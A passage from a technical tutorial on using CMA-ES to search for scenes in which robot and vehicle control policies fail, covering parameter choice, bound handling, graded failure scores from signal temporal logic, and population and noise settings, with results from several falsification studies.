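where l and h are the lower and upper bounds of parameter j. For a quantity that spans several orders of magnitude, such as light intensity, a logarithmic scale is better: θ = l(h/l)^u. On a linear scale from 1 to 500, nine tenths of the range lies above 50, and the search would seldom try a dim room.

Parameters with equal ranges can still differ in how much they affect the policy. Changing the bowl parameter by a tenth of its range may ruin the grasp, while changing the hue by a tenth of its range does nothing. CMA-ES can learn this difference, but only slowly. A tester who knows that a parameter matters little can make the search easier by leaving it out.

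Angles need special handling because 359° and 1° are only 2° apart, yet their average is 180°. Two good candidates on either side of zero would therefore move the mean to the opposite side of the circle. One remedy is to leave the angle unbounded inside CMA-ES and wrap it only when setting up the scene, so that the same two candidates can be stored as 359° and 361°, which average to 360°. Another is to search over two numbers, a and b, and use the direction of the point (a, b) as the angle, though this adds a parameter. The problem doesn't arise if the angle may vary by only 20 or 30 degrees.

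CMA-ES handles categories badly. If five mugs are numbered 1 to 5 and the search's value is rounded to pick one, the search treats mug 3 as lying between mugs 2 and 4, even though the order is arbitrary. Once σ has shrunk well below 1, nearly every candidate has the same mug and the search can no longer switch. When there are only a few categories, such as shadows on or off, it is cleanest to run a separate search for each. When there are many, the tester can have the search vary one number per category and use the category with the highest number. This removes the false order but adds a parameter per category, and most small changes to those numbers don't affect the scene.

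The tester sets the bounds according to what they think the policy ought to handle. If the bounds are too wide, the search will put the bowl out of the arm's reach and report a failure that no policy could avoid. The worst scene often lies on a bound, and a different bound would then have produced a different worst scene, so the report of the failure should include the bound.

### What to do with invalid candidates

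CMA-ES samples from a normal distribution, which is unbounded, so it will propose candidates outside the bounds even when the failure is far from them. If every parameter is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and the search starts at 0.5 with σ = 0.3 (a common choice), a candidate is within bounds on any one parameter with probability 0.90, but on all 25 with probability only 0.08. The tester can reject, penalise or repair candidates that are out of bounds, and each choice changes what CMA-ES learns from its ranking.

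*Handling bound constraints in CMA-ES* (Biedrzycki, 2019) compared 22 methods for handling bounds. In one series of tests, the optimum lay on a bound in every parameter, the hardest case. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and are higher when the search reaches good values sooner.

| Treatment of an invalid candidate | Type | 10 parameters | 100 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw again until valid | Reject | 0.71 | 0.84 |
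| Give all of them the same, worst loss | Reject | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Subtract a fixed multiple of squared distance | Penalise | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| The same, with a multiple that adapts | Penalise | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Rank below all valid candidates, by distance | Penalise | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Mirror at the bound for scoring only | Repair | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Mirror at the bound and replace the candidate | Repair | 0.38 | 0.20 |
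| Move to the bound for scoring only | Repair | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Move to the bound and replace the candidate | Repair | 0.62 | 0.21 |

**Rejecting.** If the tester draws again until the candidate is valid, every candidate in the ranking is a real test, but the cloud is lopsided. When the mean sits exactly on a bound, the valid draws lie on average 0.8σ inside it. Even a random ranking would therefore push the mean away from the bound, and a search for a failure on the bound has to overcome that push in every generation. The step size can suffer too. Chotard, Auger and Hansen (2015), in *Markov Chain Analysis of Cumulative Step-size Adaptation on a Linear Constrained Problem*, studied a simpler strategy that keeps only the best candidate, on a function that rises steadily towards a slanted wall. The search should slide uphill along the wall with ever longer steps. For some combinations of dimension,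 wall angle, population size and damping, its steps shrink instead, and it converges where there is no optimum. (Their proof covers a version whose evolution path has no memory.)

Giving every invalid candidate the same worst loss avoids the extra draws but creates ties. If more than half of a generation is invalid, some of the tied candidates enter the top half and pull the mean in arbitrary directions. That becomes more likely as n grows, which fits the fall from 0.63 to 0.14.

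**Penalising** usually means scoring the nearest valid scene and subtracting a penalty for the distance to it. The ranking then depends on the weight of the penalty relative to the loss. If the weight is too small, the candidates drift out of bounds, and if it is too large, the method amounts to rejection. CMA-ES is also no longer invariant to the scale of L, because doubling L halves the relative weight of the penalty. The adaptive version sets the weight from the spread of recent losses. Ranking all invalid candidates below the valid ones, with the least invalid first, removes the need for a weight and requires no rollouts for invalid candidates, but it provides no information about the policy outside the bounds.

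**Repairing** a candidate means turning it into a valid one before the rollout. The most important choice is which version goes into the CMA-ES update. If the repaired candidate replaces the original, the update uses steps that didn't come from the CMA-ES sampling distribution. For instance, moving candidates to the bound puts many of them at exactly the same value, and Biedrzycki found that this disrupts the adaptation so badly that searches stop much too early. Using the repaired candidate only for scoring avoids this, but if repair moves candidates to the bound, every position beyond the bound gets the same score. The scores then can't guide the search back if its sampling distribution drifts outside. In tests with the optimum well inside the bounds, that method was among the worst. Mirroring has neither flaw, because a candidate 0.1 outside the bound gets the score of the scene 0.1 inside,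 and different candidates still get different scores.

The two best methods overall were redrawing and mirroring for scoring only. Redrawing took four to five times as much computing time as mirroring, but the tests used mathematical functions that take almost no time to evaluate. When each rollout takes a minute, a few thousand extra random draws add negligible time. The functions were also free of noise, and the runs lasted up to 10,000 evaluations per parameter, so the differences may be smaller in a failure search with a few hundred rollouts. Testers should at least check how their software handles bounds, because Biedrzycki found different defaults in the Python, R and Matlab versions of CMA-ES. The Python default, which smoothly bends the scale near each bound, scored only 0.20 with 100 parameters when the optimum was on the bounds.

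Many scenes are invalid even though every parameter is within its bounds. Two objects may overlap, or a driver may press both pedals at once. Zhang, Arcaini and Hasuo first ran CMA-ES on the simulated car without any rule about the pedals. It found 264 signals that broke a requirement, but the driver pressed both pedals at once in all but 3 of them. Under a looser rule that allowed both pedals to be pressed if one was pressed only lightly, 21 of the 264 were valid.

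They then tried three penalties. With the first, the search tries to push the larger of two numbers below zero: how badly the signal breaks the rule, and how far the car stayed from breaking its requirement. The second ranks valid signals ahead of invalid ones. The third does the same but skips the simulation for invalid signals. No penalty was best in every case. When the car was required to stay below a speed of 120 and the signal could not press both pedals at once, searches with the three penalties succeeded in 18, 2 and 0 of 30 runs, respectively. For another requirement and pedal rule, the figures were 9, 28 and 26. Skipping simulations usually saved time, but a search that must satisfy the rule first gets no information about the car until it does.

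It is often better to choose parameters that can't produce an invalid scene. A single pedal signal, positive for throttle and negative for brake, makes it impossible to press both and cuts the number of parameters from ten to five. If an instruction mentions the bowl next to the plate, the tester can describe the bowl's position by its distance and direction from the plate instead of table coordinates. If no such parameters exist, a repair step like the one Zhao and colleagues used can make an invalid scene valid.

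### Geometric Red-Teaming: testing the choice of parameters

Most failure searches choose their parameters once and never test the choice, but *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests its choice. It looks for small changes to an object's shape that make a robot fail to manipulate it. The shape is a mesh, a surface of small triangles with thousands of corners, and moving each corner separately would produce spiky, unrealistic shapes. The search instead moves a few handle points and holds some anchor points still, while a solver deforms the rest of the surface smoothly. Each handle adds three parameters because it can move in three directions.

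A geometric rule first proposes up to 25 candidate handles. A vision-language model, which takes pictures and text as input, then receives four views of the object with the candidates marked and suggests groups of handles to move. For a bowl, it suggested one group to widen the rim, one to change the side profile and one to change the depth. A second prompt asks the model to pick the group most likely to give a realistic object that is hard to grasp.

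The optimiser is a simpler scheme than CMA-ES. It keeps the best few shapes from each round, copies them, and adds random noise to half of the handles. The noise comes from a Gaussian with a diagonal covariance matrix, so the scheme never learns which handles should move together. It tries 10 shapes in each of 10 rounds. For every shape, a simulated arm with a frozen policy makes 64 grasp attempts, lifts the object and shakes it.

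The main comparison used 22 household objects and Contact-GraspNet, a network that proposes grasps from depth images. The drop is relative, so a drop of 76.3% would lower a policy's success rate from 80% to 19%.

| Handles | Search | Drop in success, worst shape tried | Average rounds to a 50% drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subset | Unguided noise | 63.3% | 10.0 |
| Random subset | Optimisation | 68.4% | 9.0 |
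| All candidates | Optimisation | 71.4% | 8.9 |
| Picked by the model | Unguided noise | 65.1% | 10.0 |
| Picked by the model | Optimisation | 76.3% | 7.3 |

Optimising and picking the handles helped more together than separately. Optimisation added 11 points with the picked handles but only 5 with a random subset of the same average size. Picking the handles added 8 points with optimisation and 2 without. Unguided noise was already a strong baseline, though, which suggests that grasp failures were common among the deformed shapes.

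The all-handles result is the most useful for deciding how many parameters to include. When every candidate handle can move, the search can reproduce practically any shape that the picked handles allow, so the worst shape available to it is at least as bad. Yet the drop it found was 5 points smaller, probably because 100 shapes are too few to explore up to 75 parameters. Its shapes were also more distorted, with a measure of surface complexity rising over four times as much. Using all the handles still beat using a random subset, so extra parameters seem worth including only when the tester doesn't know which ones matter. The comparison is limited because each drop is the largest of about 100 noisy measurements, and Goel and colleagues give no error bars for the 5-point gap.

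CMA-ES would probably have had the same problem. Its default population for 75 parameters is 16, so 100 shapes would be enough for only about six generations.

In other tasks, people sometimes chose handles better than the model did. For a policy that opens drawers, hand-picked handles gave a drop of 98.9%, against 61.9% for the model's. For plug insertion, the better choice depended on the policy's inputs. Hand-picked handles did better against a policy that receives only positions (74% against 67%), apparently because they changed the surfaces that touch. The model's did better against a policy that also receives the plug's shape as a point cloud (78% against 72%).

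Goel and colleagues also tested a tighter bound, which capped the average distance the handles could move. They scaled any larger deformation down by a common factor, which preserves its direction. The drop for grasping shrank from 76.3% to 58.3%, and the change in surface complexity almost vanished. Even very slight deformations could therefore break the policy, but how badly it appeared to fail depended on the cap.

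To check the results outside the simulator, they printed two of the deformed USB plugs in plastic and attempted 40 insertions with each on a real arm. The position-only policy succeeded in 90% of attempts with the normal plug, 22.5% with one deformed plug and 55% with the other. The simulator had predicted 25% and 45% for the deformed plugs. In grasping tests with 20 attempts per shape, success fell from 80% to 30% for a mustard bottle and from 90% to 35% for a screwdriver.

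They then retrained the insertion policy in simulation, separately for each deformed plug, with the normal plug included. On the real arm, success with the deformed plugs rose to 90% and 82.5%. The deformed plugs therefore do fit the socket, so the original failures came from the policy and not from an impossible task. Retraining may have made the policy worse with the normal plug. In simulation, the policy retrained on the first deformed plug succeeded with the normal one 87.5% of the time, down from 96%. Goel and colleagues report no test of either retrained policy on the other deformed plug, so it is unclear whether each policy learned to handle deformed plugs in general or only the one it was trained on.

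## Turning a run into a failure score

CMA-ES ranks candidate scenes by score, so every rollout has to produce a number. With a pass/fail score, all candidates tie until the first failure. Suppose one scene in a thousand makes the policy fail, and the search varies 25 parameters with the default 13 candidates per generation. If the candidates are no more likely to fail than average scenes, the first failure takes about 1,000 rollouts, or 77 generations. That failure then gets only 38% of the weight in the new mean, and the rest goes to five candidates chosen arbitrarily from the twelve that passed.

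A graded score also ranks the runs that passed, for example by how firmly the arm held the bowl, so the search can move toward failures from the first generation.

*Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (Ernst, Zhang and Sedwards, 2018) reports tests of CMA-ES and uniform random sampling on a simulated car with an automatic gearbox. One requirement was that the car must go faster than 40 whenever it is in fourth gear. The score measured how far the speed stayed above 40 in that gear, so all runs that never reached fourth gear got the same score. With 300 simulations per trial, CMA-ES found a run that broke the requirement in 6 of 50 trials, and random sampling found one in 49. When the same test was done for third gear, which the car reaches sooner, both methods succeeded in every trial, and CMA-ES needed 13 simulations on average while random sampling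 needed 41. A tester could fix the fourth-gear score by ranking the runs that never reach that gear by their top speed.

### What to measure

For collisions, the obvious loss is the negative of the smallest distance between the robot and the obstacle during the run, but this ignores speed. Suppose one car brakes gently and stops 2 metres behind a parked lorry, while another approaches the lorry at 20 metres per second and swerves when it is 5 metres away. The first car gets the higher loss, although the second was a quarter of a second from a crash. Time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, ranks the second car as closer to a crash. Both measures are zero at contact, however minor or severe the collision, so a tester who wants to find the worst crash has to add something like the impact speed.

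Time to completion is useful when a policy slows down before it starts to fail. An arm that needs three attempts to grasp a bowl takes longer than one that needs only one. But all runs that time out get the same score, and a distant bowl takes longer to fetch even if the policy is flawless.

Task progress can be used to rank failed runs. If the arm has to reach, grasp, lift and place the bowl, the loss can be the number of stages it did not complete, plus a fraction for how far it was from completing the next one. Every successful run gets zero, so the tester still needs a second measure, such as how close the grip came to slipping, to guide the search until it finds the first failure.

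A tester can score a run by how far it deviates from normal behaviour, without defining stages or distances for each task. Watanabe and colleagues did this in their spotlight search, measuring how far the gripper strayed from the path it took under normal light. This suited their search because only the light changed and the objects stayed in place, so the normal path was still a good one.

A bad policy can also pass a test that uses only one measure. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes a car that keeps such long safety distances that it can't change lanes in time to leave the motorway. The car never crashes, so it passes a test scored only on collisions. Some searches therefore combine several measures, as *Eva-VLA* does, but then the tester has to decide how to weight them.

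### Scores from formal requirements

Control engineers have a systematic way to build a graded score. They write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how measured quantities change over time. From the formula and the recorded run, a program computes the robustness value ρ, which is how far the run stayed from breaking the requirement. A few rules cover most formulas:

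| Part of the requirement | Its robustness value |
|---|---|
| x is greater than c | x − c |
| not A | minus the value of A |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always A | the smallest value of A over time |
| eventually A | the largest value of A over time |

The run met the requirement if ρ is positive and broke it if ρ is negative. A failure search maximises L = −ρ.

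Take the requirement "always stay more than 0.5 m from the obstacle". If d(t) is the distance at time t, the rules give

$$\rho = \min_t \,\big(d(t) - 0.5\big)$$

For a run of four seconds, the calculation might look like this:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance (m) | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Distance − 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The smallest value in the bottom row is 0.2, so ρ = 0.2 and L = −0.2. If the arm's closest distance to the obstacle in another scene is 0.4 m, ρ is −0.1 and the search has found a failure. With a pass/fail score, the run in the table would get the same score as one that never came within two metres of the obstacle.

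"Eventually" is used for tasks that the robot has to complete. The requirement "the bowl must eventually be within 0.05 m of the plate's centre" has a value ρ equal to the maximum of (0.05 − distance) over all times t. If the bowl's closest distance to the centre is 0.12 m, ρ is −0.07.

Each of these values depends on a single moment. An arm that passes the obstacle at 0.7 m gets the same ρ as one that stays 0.7 m away for the whole run. Some researchers have replaced the minimum and maximum over time with integrals over the whole run.

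### When the units decide the ranking

Now add a second requirement, that the gripper's force must always stay below 40 newtons. The two requirements are joined by "and", so ρ is the smaller of the two margins. Here are two runs that meet both requirements:

| Run | Distance margin | Force margin | ρ with distance in metres | ρ with distance in millimetres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 m | 25 N | 0.2 | 25 |
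| B | 0.3 m | 1 N | 0.3 | 1 |

With distance in metres, the force has no effect on the score, so run A ranks as closer to failure even though run B came within one newton of the force limit. With distance in millimetres, the force determines both scores and B ranks as closer. The ranking step in CMA-ES can't correct for the choice of unit, because the unit changes the margins before the program combines them.

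When a run meets both parts of an "and", ρ is the smaller of their two values, so the larger one has no effect, while in an "or" the larger value sets ρ and the smaller one has no effect. Many industrial requirements contain an implicit "or", because "if A then B" means "not A, or B". In *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) give the example of a car that must go faster than 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4,000 rpm. At 3,000 rpm and a speed of 25, the two values are 1,000 and 5, so ρ is 1,000 and the speed has no influence. They call this the scale problem, and adding and multiplying the values instead of taking the maximum and minimum does not solve it.

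To measure the effect, they required a simulated car to keep its speed and its engine speed below fixed limits. They then multiplied the car's speed and its limit by the same factor, which is equivalent to changing the unit. The table gives the number of successful trials out of 30, averaged over five speed limits.

| Speed multiplied by | CMA-ES on the combined score | CMA-ES with separate scores |
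|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 29.6 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 11.2 | 28.0 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 27.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 28.0 |

The car could break the speed limit but not the limit on engine speed. Multiplying the speed by 10 brought the two quantities to roughly similar sizes, but it made the search much worse. The engine speed then had the smaller margin, so the search wasted its runs pushing the engine towards a limit that it can't exceed. Rescaling helps only if the tester already knows which requirement the system can break.

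The last column shows Zhang and colleagues' remedy. Two CMA-ES searches take turns, each minimizing the margin of a different requirement. A bandit algorithm, a rule for dividing trials among options with unknown rewards, gives more turns to the search that has reduced its margin by the larger percentage, but still runs the other occasionally. Comparing percentages removes the scale problem because they have no units. When "or" joins the requirements, the system fails only if it violates both at the same moment, so each search scores its own requirement only at moments when the other is already violated.

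This remedy divides the rollouts between two searches, and the 2019 version handles only two requirements at a time. The benefit also varies. For one fuel controller requirement expressed in its original units, the average number of successes in 30 trials rose only from 14.4 to 16.4.

### CMA-ES in control engineering

Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas started this line of work in 2009, when they proposed looking for failures by minimising robustness. Two tools, Breach and S-TaLiRo, soon made the method available for models in Simulink, the standard modelling software in the car industry. Breach users could choose CMA-ES or other optimisers, including simulated annealing, which changes a single candidate at random and sometimes accepts a worse one, and a version of Nelder–Mead, which moves a small group of points through the search space by fixed geometric rules.

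*Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhang, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) compared the three optimisers, alone and combined with two versions of a tree search, on a gearbox, a fuel controller and a free-floating robot. The experiments covered eight requirements, with ten trials each.

| Search | Successes in 80 trials, alone | With tree search (two versions) |
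|---|---|---|
| Uniform random sampling | 41 | – |
| CMA-ES | 56 | 73 and 75 |
| Nelder–Mead | 30 | 66 and 67 |
| Simulated annealing | 25 | 65 and 69 |

CMA-ES was the best of the three optimisers, but the other two did worse than random sampling. Breach runs Nelder–Mead without randomness, so its ten trials of a requirement all succeeded or all failed, which makes its figure less informative than one from ten independent trials. Random sampling beat CMA-ES on two of the eight requirements, by 10 successes to 6 and by 10 to 3. One of these was another rule that applies only in a particular gear.

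The comparison by Ernst, Zhang and Sedwards shows a similar pattern. Over seven requirements, CMA-ES succeeded in 296 of 350 trials and random sampling in 214. CMA-ES failed in 54 trials, 44 of them on the fourth-gear requirement. It was clearly better than random sampling when the score helped guide the search, and far worse when the score was flat.

The tree search uses the order of events in time. It divides the car's input into five time segments and the range of throttle and brake values in each segment into 15 boxes. It starts by picking boxes for the first few segments. CMA-ES then searches for the lowest robustness within those boxes for up to 15 seconds, and can use any values in the later segments. The tree search uses the result to decide which boxes to try next. It returns often to promising boxes but also tries ones it has rarely tried. If this finds no failure, CMA-ES searches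 the best boxes for another 300 seconds.

The tree search helps when a failure needs one thing to happen before another. One requirement was that the car stay below a speed of 100 for the first 29 seconds or above 65 throughout the final second. To break it, the car had to reach 100 and then slow to 65 or less in the final second. Because of the "or", one margin can hide the other. CMA-ES alone broke this requirement in 4 of 10 trials, and with the tree search it did so in 7. But the extra exploration raised the average time from 194 seconds to about 700 on a requirement that CMA-ES alone already broke in every trial.

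A simpler way to use the order of events is to fix the best first segment, then the best second segment, and so on. *Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification* (Ernst, Hasuo and colleagues, 2018) showed that this sometimes greatly improves the search. With 15 choices for each of five segments, the search considers 75 options instead of 759,375 combinations. The method can miss failures that begin harmlessly, because it never revisits an earlier segment.

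Some failures need several conditions at once, such as the arm moving fast while a hand is close to it. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (Sato, Waga and Hasuo, 2020) adapts CMA-ES to find inputs that meet every condition on a list. The paper's aim is to design such inputs rather than to find failures, but the search problem is the same. In one example, the car had to reach third gear while keeping its engine speed below 2,400 rpm and its speed below 60. A negative margin on a condition means the input missed it.

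| Input | Engine-speed margin | Speed margin | Gear margin | Smallest margin | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,400 | 59.9 | −2 | −2 | 7 |
| 2 | −9 | 2 | 1 | −9 | 5 |
| 3 | −180 | 2 | −1 | −180 | 8 |

Input 1 is the best when inputs are scored by their smallest margin, even though the driver in that run holds the brake down and never touches the throttle. Input 2 meets two of the conditions and misses the third by only 9 rpm. The adapted method treats one condition as the main goal and the others as constraints. It ranks the candidates separately on the main goal, on how badly they miss each constraint and on how many constraints they miss. It then adds up the ranks, which have no units, and picks input 2 because it has the lowest sum.

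On a harder version with a limit of 2,300 rpm, plain CMA-ES failed in all 20 trials. The adapted method succeeded in 9 when the engine speed was the main goal, and in none when the gear was. Over all eight problems, the adapted method succeeded in 137 of 160 trials with the best choice of main goal and 104 with the worst. The same CMA-ES software without the ranking succeeded in 106, so the gain depends on choosing the main goal well. Sato and colleagues suggest using the condition that looks hardest to meet, but leave a method for choosing it to future work.

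CMA-ES is still used in this field. Research groups compare their tools every year in the ARCH-COMP competition, and *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round for falsification. Eight tools took part, with ten trials per requirement and a limit of 1,500 simulations per trial. One of them, ForeSee, offers only CMA-ES because its developers found that it outperformed other optimisers. ForeSee avoids the scale problem by using a tree search to choose which part of the formula to try to falsify, so it never compares margins in different units. Other entrants use reinforcement learning, decision trees or, in one case, a large language model that proposes the next inputs.

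Neural networks control two of the competition's models. One holds a magnet at a set height above an electromagnet, and the other keeps the pressure in a steam condenser between 87 and 87.5. The magnet controller also appeared in the 2019 bandit experiments, where CMA-ES on the combined score found violations of one requirement in an average of 20.8 of 30 trials and of another in 27.2. With separate scores, the averages were 22.6 and 30. These networks receive a few numbers instead of camera images, so the results are weak evidence about how well CMA-ES would work on a VLA.

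### Scores that reward the wrong thing

A search maximises its score, which may not measure what the tester intended. Suppose the score is the gripper's deviation from its normal path, and the search can also move the bowl. If the bowl moves 20 cm and the arm follows it correctly, the gripper ends up about 20 cm from its normal path and the run succeeds. If the bowl stays put and the gripper closes 2 cm to one side of it, the run fails with a much smaller deviation. The first scene scores higher, so the search will collect unusual successes instead of failures.

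One remedy is a fixed penalty for failure, as in the spotlight loss of Watanabe and colleagues. The penalty must exceed the largest deviation possible in a successful run, or some successes will still outrank failures. For single rollouts, the tester can avoid choosing a penalty by ranking all failures above all successes and using deviation only to order the runs within each group. Neither remedy helps before the first failure, because until then the search still favours successful runs with large deviations. It is better to measure deviation from a path that a motion planner computes for the changed scene. This requires a planner that can solve the task, and it still penalises a policy that takes a different but equally good route.

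Low progress has a different flaw: an impossible scene gets the highest possible loss however good the policy is. Where bounds and repair steps don't rule out such scenes, the tester can run a reference controller in each scene, perhaps one that knows the exact positions of the objects, and use the difference:

$$L(\theta) = \text{progress of the reference} - \text{progress of the policy}$$

If the task is impossible, neither the policy nor the reference makes progress, and the loss is zero. If only the policy fails, the loss is high. This requires a second rollout per scene, and the search will miss any scene in which the reference also fails, even if a better controller could have succeeded. The tester still has to check afterwards that the task was possible in the scenes the search reports.

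Even a formal requirement can score expected behavior as a failure. The fuel controller in the gearbox studies switches modes 10 seconds into the run, causing a large, expected spike in the air-fuel mixture. Ernst, Zhang and Sedwards note that a search would trivially report this spike as a failure, so the requirement applies only from second 11. As a result, the search also misses any real fault that occurs during the switch.

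Testers can also add their own knowledge to the score. ATheNA, another tool in the 2026 competition, averages the robustness value with a score that its developers write by hand for each requirement. For one rule about first gear, they gave robustness no weight and used only a handwritten score that favours inputs whose first three throttle settings are close to 35%, 0% and 50%. They found such patterns by reverse-engineering the models, which a tester with a black box can't do. A score this specific steers the search towards a failure that the tester already suspects and away from others.

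The worst failure is often not the most likely one, so a score can also include how likely a situation is. Feng and colleagues multiply the chance that the car fails in a situation by how often that situation occurs on the road. Estimating those frequencies requires driving records. For a robot arm in a kitchen, there may be no record of how often the lamp and the bowl are in a given position.

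## Setting the population, the repeats and the budget

A generation with λ candidates and k rollouts per candidate uses λk rollouts, so raising either number leaves fewer generations for the same budget. With 25 test parameters, the default population is 13. A budget of 500 rollouts then allows 38 generations if each candidate runs once, but only nine if each runs four times. Hansen advises testers to leave the other defaults of CMA-ES alone, though they may slow the learning of the covariance matrix when the loss is noisy.

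### Where to start, and how wide

The search can start from the normal scene. A failure near it is easy to understand because it departs only slightly from ordinary use, but a good policy handles nearly every scene nearby. If all the candidates in the first few generations get almost the same score, either the search has started on a plateau or the score is too coarse. A tester who has already run a small random batch can rerun the few highest-scoring scenes and start from the worst of them. The reruns are needed because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck. Hansen suggests drawing the starting point at random from the allowed range. This suits repeated searches, because they tend to find the same failure if they all start from the same scene.

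Hansen suggests an initial step size of 0.3 times the range, or σ = 0.3 if every parameter runs from 0 to 1. A smaller σ keeps the candidates near the start and inside the bounds, but it can trap the search at the nearest local optimum. Nomura, Akimoto and Ono (2024), in *CMA-ES with Learning Rate Adaptation*, show this on a one-dimensional Rastrigin function, which has its best point at 0 and a worse local optimum near each of the neighbouring whole numbers. They started the mean at 3 and calculated the path that the sampling distribution would follow if every update were an exact average. The mean reached 0 when the starting distribution was wide, but settled in a local optimum when it was narrow. A distribution wider than the gaps between the optima averages over them, so the update follows the overall slope.

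An initial σ that is too small wastes rollouts even when there is only one peak. In the log, σ rises steadily while the scores improve slowly. With 25 parameters and the default settings, σ grows by about 8% per generation when the evolution path is one and a half times its expected length. At that rate, σ takes about 30 generations, or 400 rollouts, to grow from 0.03 to 0.3. Starting too wide usually wastes fewer. The first generations then amount to random sampling, many candidates fall outside the bounds, and σ falls steadily. A tester with a few hundred rollouts should therefore lean towards a larger initial σ, unless only failures close to the normal scene are of interest.

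### How many candidates per generation

For a fixed budget, a small population allows more generations, while a large one averages over more candidates, which makes each move of the mean more reliable and helps the search get past local peaks. Hansen estimates that, on the simplest round function, progress per evaluation hardly depends on λ, because a larger population can make up for having fewer generations by taking longer steps. But the search still needs some generations to adjust σ. With 500 rollouts and 100 candidates per generation, it gets only five, so it does little better than random sampling.

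When λ is too small for the problem, the mean jumps back and forth, σ may shrink early, and repeated searches end in different scenes. The rollouts run out while the average score is still rising if λ is too large for the budget. The default λ is a sensible first choice if the score is smooth and repeatable. Noise and multiple peaks in the score are reasons to increase λ.

### When the same scene gets different scores

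If the tester runs each scene four times and counts failures, the measured failure rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. With 13 candidates and only five possible values, ties are certain. If every scene has a true failure rate of 5%, on average between 10 and 11 of the 13 candidates will show no failures.

Candidates that don't tie may still end up in the wrong order. Suppose the policy truly fails in 30% of rollouts in one scene and 50% in another. The chances of ranking them correctly are:

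| Rollouts per scene | Correct order | Tie | Wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| 4 | 60% | 24% | 17% |
| 16 | 84% | 7% | 9% |

Going from one rollout to four breaks half of the ties, but it puts some of the tied candidates in the wrong order, so the share of wrong orderings doesn't fall. A graded score breaks the ties with fewer rollouts.

Noise also inflates the best score in each generation. If 13 scenes all have a true failure rate of 30% and each runs four times, the highest observed failure rate will average 69%. A plot of the best score can therefore look impressive even when the search has made no progress. The generation's average score is a better guide, because it rises only if the search distribution has moved toward scenes where the policy does worse.

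Hansen warns that the evolution path fails to find nearly optimal step sizes when the loss is very noisy. A bias towards larger step sizes can help, but it makes it harder to decide when to stop.

### Repeats, a larger population or slower learning

The tester can fight noise by repeating each rollout, by increasing λ, or by making the search react less to each generation. Nomura and colleagues show how the last two are related. Write φ for the numbers that describe the sampling distribution, its mean and covariance. One update is then approximately

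$$\phi \leftarrow \phi + \eta\, g + \frac{\eta}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\, \varepsilon$$

where g is the update that infinitely many candidates would give, ε is a random error, and η is a learning rate that shrinks the whole step. Over 1/η generations, the useful parts add up to g. The errors partly cancel, and their variance adds up to (1/η) × (η²/λ) = η/λ times the variance of ε. Halving the learning rate therefore reduces the noise as much as doubling the population does. (The derivation assumes a large λ and leaves out the evolution paths.)

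The error has two sources: which scenes the search happened to draw, and how the rollouts in them happened to turn out. Repeats reduce only the second, whereas a larger population or a lower learning rate reduces both. In a deterministic simulator repeats are pure waste. The default formulas also let CMA-ES learn the covariance matrix faster when λ is larger, but they give no credit for repeats. For 25 parameters, 500 rollouts and positive weights only, they work out as follows:

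| Candidates | Rollouts each | Complete generations | Share of the starting matrix replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1 | 38 | 29% |
| 13 | 4 | 9 | 8% |
| 52 | 1 | 9 | 29% |

The last two rows use the same number of rollouts, but the search with 52 different scenes gives far more information about the shape. Extra rollouts should therefore usually go to new scenes. Repeats make sense if loading a scene takes much longer than running it, or if the score is defined over several rollouts. For example, Zhao and colleagues looked for scenes in which the policy sometimes fails and sometimes succeeds, which can't be detected from a single rollout.

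Nomura and colleagues adjust η automatically during the search. Their method raises η, up to its ordinary value of 1, when recent updates agree with one another, and lowers it when they mostly cancel. The mean and the covariance have separate learning rates. When the mean's learning rate falls, the method increases σ, because slower learning calls for longer steps. It never has to rerun a scene to measure its noise.

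Lowering the learning rate η helps on functions with many peaks as well as on noisy ones. In the one-dimensional example, a simulated search with a wide start and a small η stayed close to the ideal path, while searches with a larger η strayed from it and got trapped. With the automatic method, CMA-ES did well on both kinds of function without any tuning of the learning rate. But slow learning takes more generations. At η = 0.1, ten generations amount to one full update, so a search of 38 generations makes fewer than four. The method is better suited to budgets of thousands of rollouts, when the tester doesn't know in advance how much noise to expect.

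### The objection to ranking

All these remedies keep the ranking. In *Regret-Aware Black-Box Optimization with Natural Gradients, Trust-Regions and Entropy Control*, Hüttenrauch and Neumann (2022) argue that, under noise, a method that ranks single evaluations favours lucky ones and no longer maximises the expected score. They propose an improved version of Model-based Relative Entropy Stochastic Search (MORE), which also samples from a normal distribution but fits a quadratic surface to the candidates' scores instead of ranking them. It then moves the distribution towards higher predicted scores, limiting how much the distribution may change at each step. The fit averages over the noise, and a score ten times higher counts for more than one slightly higher.

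Suppose that scenes of type A give a loss of 10 in 30% of rollouts and 0 in the rest, so their expected loss is 3, while scenes of type B give a loss of 6 every time. A search for the highest expected loss should move toward B. But if a generation has six scenes of each type and runs each scene once, every A scene that happens to give a loss of 10 outranks every B scene. With the default weights, the A scenes then receive 55% of the total weight in the new mean, on average.

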